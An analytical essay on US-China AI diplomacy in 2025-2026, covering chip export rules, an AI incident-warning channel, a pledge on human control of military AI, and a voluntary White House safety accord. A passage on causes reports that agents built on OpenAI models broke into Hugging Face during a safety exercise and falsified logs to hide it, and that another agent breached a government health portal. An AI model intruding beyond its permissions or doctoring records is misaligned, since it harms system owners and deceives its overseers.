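The easing of chip restrictions in 2025 is the only case in the table where one country let its rival have a significant AI advantage it had been withholding. The American government did this for commercial reasons, at a time when it was speaking least about shared risk. It wanted a share of the revenue, Nvidia wanted the customers, and China had shown that it could cut off minerals that American industry needs. The sales probably did nothing for safety, since they gave China more computing power and the United States asked for no precautions in return.

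The tighter chip export rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, the day Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, could hurt China a good deal. HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that exporters now need licences to ship advanced AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, although companies headquartered in the United States are exempt. The rule aims to stop Chinese companies from renting the chips abroad. The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* reports that the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had forecast that rented overseas data centres would supply nearly a third of China's advanced computing power by the end of 2027.

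Trump has said he would sell China only "older chips". HeadTopics reports that he might allow sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two or three years, when they are no longer the most advanced, a concession a government can make without giving up any of its lead.

China did hold back in one respect. Its commerce ministry threatened countermeasures and said the new rule violated understandings between the two presidents. But on 24 November it extended its pause on the export curbs for gallium, germanium and antimony, when it could have retaliated by letting the pause expire. The Straits Times reported two explanations, neither related to the dangers of AI. Zhou Mi, a researcher at the ministry, told the newspaper that Beijing was being patient while the Americans decided what they wanted. The newspaper adds that Xi wants calm relations before a Communist Party leadership congress in 2027.

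### The dialogue with two names

The two governments discussed AI risk again in September 2026. During the eighth round of trade consultations, officials held what the Chinese commerce ministry called their first dialogue on AI, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). It was the first under that arrangement, but the two governments had already discussed AI in Geneva. *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026), from Taiwan's United Daily News, reports that Vice Premier He Lifeng and the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, chaired the meeting.

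*The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) described private talks between the two countries about safeguards that Trump was rejecting in public. When the presidents met at the White House on 24 September, Xi urged that AI remain under human control and Trump resisted new curbs, according to *'Under human control'* (The Business Times, 2026).

They nevertheless agreed to continue the dialogue and to set up a channel to warn each other about AI incidents. The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and promised a meeting by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). It also said the two leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). Beijing continued to call the talks the China-U.S.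 AI Dialogue.

In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge said that before the channel could work, each government must require its own AI companies to report serious incidents. The governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one warns the other, and probably assign technical staff to it. He thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks by itself, breaking into websites in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

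A channel like this is not restraint, because each country can use it and still build whatever it likes. Using it honestly would require a small sacrifice, though, because a government that reports an accident reveals something about its own systems' weaknesses to its rival. This is presumably why Triolo thinks the channel's survival depends on how well it protects sensitive information.

The channel is closer to Olof Palme's common security than to a global public good. Bessent said in a speech on 10 November that the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The two adversaries would reassure each other, and other countries would benefit only indirectly. That autumn, Washington also declined a French proposal that G7 countries share information about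 AI incidents. It was evidently more willing to discuss accidents with its main rival than with a group of allies, so it does not seem to have been acting on a general belief that everyone shares the risk.

Bessent also expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. In a 2026 article in the Chinese magazine Caixin, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, Gilad Abiri argued that they should go further and discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. Such discussions could lead to real burdens on companies in both countries. United Daily News gave 27 November as the date of the next round of talks, but it is unclear whether the two sides met that day.

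Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, thinks the dialogue's modest results in September may already be close to the most that current relations allow. The United States is ahead, but China is near enough to believe it can catch up, so both have a reason to keep competing. He still thinks the talks could build some confidence and help each government understand the risks.

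### The military pledge in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific leaders' summit. The next day Bessent told the broadcaster CNBC that they had made a promise about military AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him giving more than one version of it:

- Humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes.
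- AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions".
- Nobody should launch a "major military operation" without a human being involved.

The first version would be a severe limit, because an armed drone that picks its own target makes a military decision, and a human would have to take part each time. Under the last version, a general could approve a campaign in the morning and let thousands of drones choose their targets for the rest of the day. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* raises the same question of whether a commander would have to confirm every strike or only the whole operation. No army is likely to start a major operation without human involvement, so the last version would restrict neither country.

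There is also some doubt about what Xi promised. No written statement from the talks included the pledge, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. In China's official account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said that the two countries should guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control, but the account does not mention a pledge about military decisions. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that more than a week after the meeting, neither government had explained how the pledge would work or be monitored.

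A strict pledge would matter to both armed forces. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that the Chinese military wants AI so that it can decide and act faster than its adversaries. Waiting for a human to confirm each decision would slow it down. He also warned that without clear limits, commanders under the pressure of war may accept whatever the machine recommends. Humans would then contribute very little to the decisions they were formally involved in.

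Trump made a broader announcement when he got home, telling reporters that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) calls this a new move for a president who had insisted that regulation would help China win, but found no details on what the guardrails would be or when the two countries would negotiate them. Frudd's *Bessent* (2026) reports that Trump told a Fox News reporter that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but not if they would "destroy trillions of dollars of value".

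The leaders' public speeches at the summit added little, since Xi left out AI safety and Trump rejected global regulation. Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin also issued a declaration that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" and agreed to talk about reducing nuclear risks. The declaration was an obvious opportunity to extend the 2024 promise on human control to Russia, but Global Times' summary in *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) mentions no such step. Trump and Xi planned to meet again in December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

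### Signs that the race continued

Bessent told CNBC that the military pledge had "nothing to do with competition" and that the United States "must stay ahead". He claimed that Chinese models were behind AI-based cyberattacks and argued that the best defence was for American laboratories to remain at the frontier, which makes the danger a reason to go faster. Even if he is right about the attacks, his argument gives China no reason to slow down, and Chinese officials could say much the same about American models.

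Trump said "whoever wins SI wins", using "SI" to mean super intelligence. A president who expects the winner's lead to be permanent has little reason to delay in exchange for a promise. In September, Trump had said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times. Cui Fan, a professor at the University of International Business and Economics in Beijing, told Global Times that Washington seems to want the two countries to manage the risks together while it keeps its technological advantage.

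Domestic policy in the United States also suggests a lack of restraint. In June 2026 Trump replaced Biden's memorandum on AI in national security. The new one orders the government to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit how it uses their products, according to Tanner and colleagues. Frudd reports that on 30 September, days after the White House announced the dialogue with China, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones. Trump continues to promote building data centres despite opposition from voters in both parties, and says he will not let American companies build them abroad.

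China has also been building up its own chip industry. Bessent said that China had ordered few H200 chips because it was developing domestic ones, which he thought were "probably many years behind". His estimate suits his policy, so it deserves some caution. But if China is turning down foreign chips to develop its own, it is preparing for a long competition.

The White House accord of September 2026 is the nearest the American government has come to new limits on its own companies. Trump signed it with SpaceX, which owns xAI, and with Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. It is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. It became more specific on 3 December, when officials and the companies agreed on dates, which CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists:

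- By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety. It is also to announce how it will introduce controls that monitor alignment and keep models from accessing computer systems "in unexpected ways".
- By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum standards for those controls, and an independent committee of its board "will aim to" meet and review its compliance.

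Outsiders will be able to check some of this, such as whether a company has hired an auditor. But the published milestones do not require a company to delay a model or give up a capability, so it could meet every date while training its next system as fast as before. China is not a party, so the accord is also not an agreement between rivals to restrain themselves.

### What brought about the opening

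In 2026, the United States and China made statements and began to set up a warning channel. These steps fall short of restraint, but they are still surprising because the U.S. administration had spent eighteen months dismissing such talks. Four causes are plausible.

None of the officials quoted in these accounts cites Bletchley, Seoul, a UN resolution or any other earlier declaration as a reason for the opening. The Chinese commerce ministry credited the "important consensus between the two heads of state". Bessent's speech of 10 November was the most likely place for such a reference, because he used it to explain the dialogue's purpose. In his reported remarks, he mentioned the risks, the danger of misunderstanding and the "responsibilities of leadership", but no declaration. He does not seem to have cited even the 2024 nuclear statement, the closest precedent for the military pledge he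 announced ten days later.

The earlier texts may still have made the talks easier to hold without being the reason anyone wanted them. China's foreign ministry called for human control of AI in 2023, Xi repeated the idea at both meetings in the autumn of 2026, and Bessent promised to keep "human judgment firmly in command". Safety institutes have worked since Bletchley on the kind of testing methods that Bessent wants to exchange, and Triolo suggests that existing safety institutions could run the incident channel.

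**The breaches by AI agents** fit the content of the deal better. In July 2026, during a safety exercise, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and falsified logs to try to hide what they had done. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. Two months after the July breach, Trump and Xi agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents. The American companies promised to stop models from accessing systems "in unexpected ways", which is almost exactly what had gone wrong.

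But outside experts, not the negotiators, have linked the breaches to the channel. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* lists better communication about AI risks among the combined results of the presidents' May and September meetings, so some of the groundwork may predate the July breach. The breaches could also have pushed Washington away from cooperation, since Bessent cited cyberattacks as a reason to stay ahead. By November Trump had another reason to sound concerned, because growing technology outages at home had led him to replace the White House's cyber director, according to KJZZ.

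**Pressure from inside the industry** is a weaker explanation for the talks with China. Company leaders and staff did call for a slower pace in 2026, but neither the dialogue nor the channel slows anyone down. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, published a prominent essay warning about losing control of superintelligence on 22 November, three days after the Shenzhen meeting and too late to influence it. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, shared the essay and called for a pause in advanced AI development. Such pressure may explain more of the White House accord, which the companies signed. The industry is divided, however, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, is among the most prominent American supporters of selling advanced chips to China.

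**Trade bargaining** is the explanation with the most direct evidence. The US treasury secretary and China's chief trade negotiator led the September dialogue as part of the trade consultations, and officials prepared the November round through the same mechanism. Both governments had a trade truce to protect. China was buying American soybeans and aircraft, and the United States wanted more Chinese minerals. An AI dialogue gave both presidents something to announce while giving up little. Kuo Yu-jen of National Sun Yat-sen University in Taiwan thinks China has an interest in simply prolonging the talks, according to *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026). Even in the 2015 pledge on commercial hacking, which the two governments made under the threat of American sanctions, China agreed to stop doing something specific.

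Trade explains the timing and the choice of negotiators better than it explains why AI was the subject. George Chen of The Asia Group said of the Shenzhen meeting that agriculture was much simpler to advance than AI and chips, so if the presidents had only wanted an easy success, farm goods would have been a better choice. Some concern about AI probably helped put it on the agenda, and the July breaches are the most likely source of that concern.

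The trade truce expires on 10 January 2027. If it collapses and officials still use the incident channel, the dialogue did not depend on trade alone. If the dialogue stops when the truce does, fear of a shared danger was probably never strong enough to sustain it.
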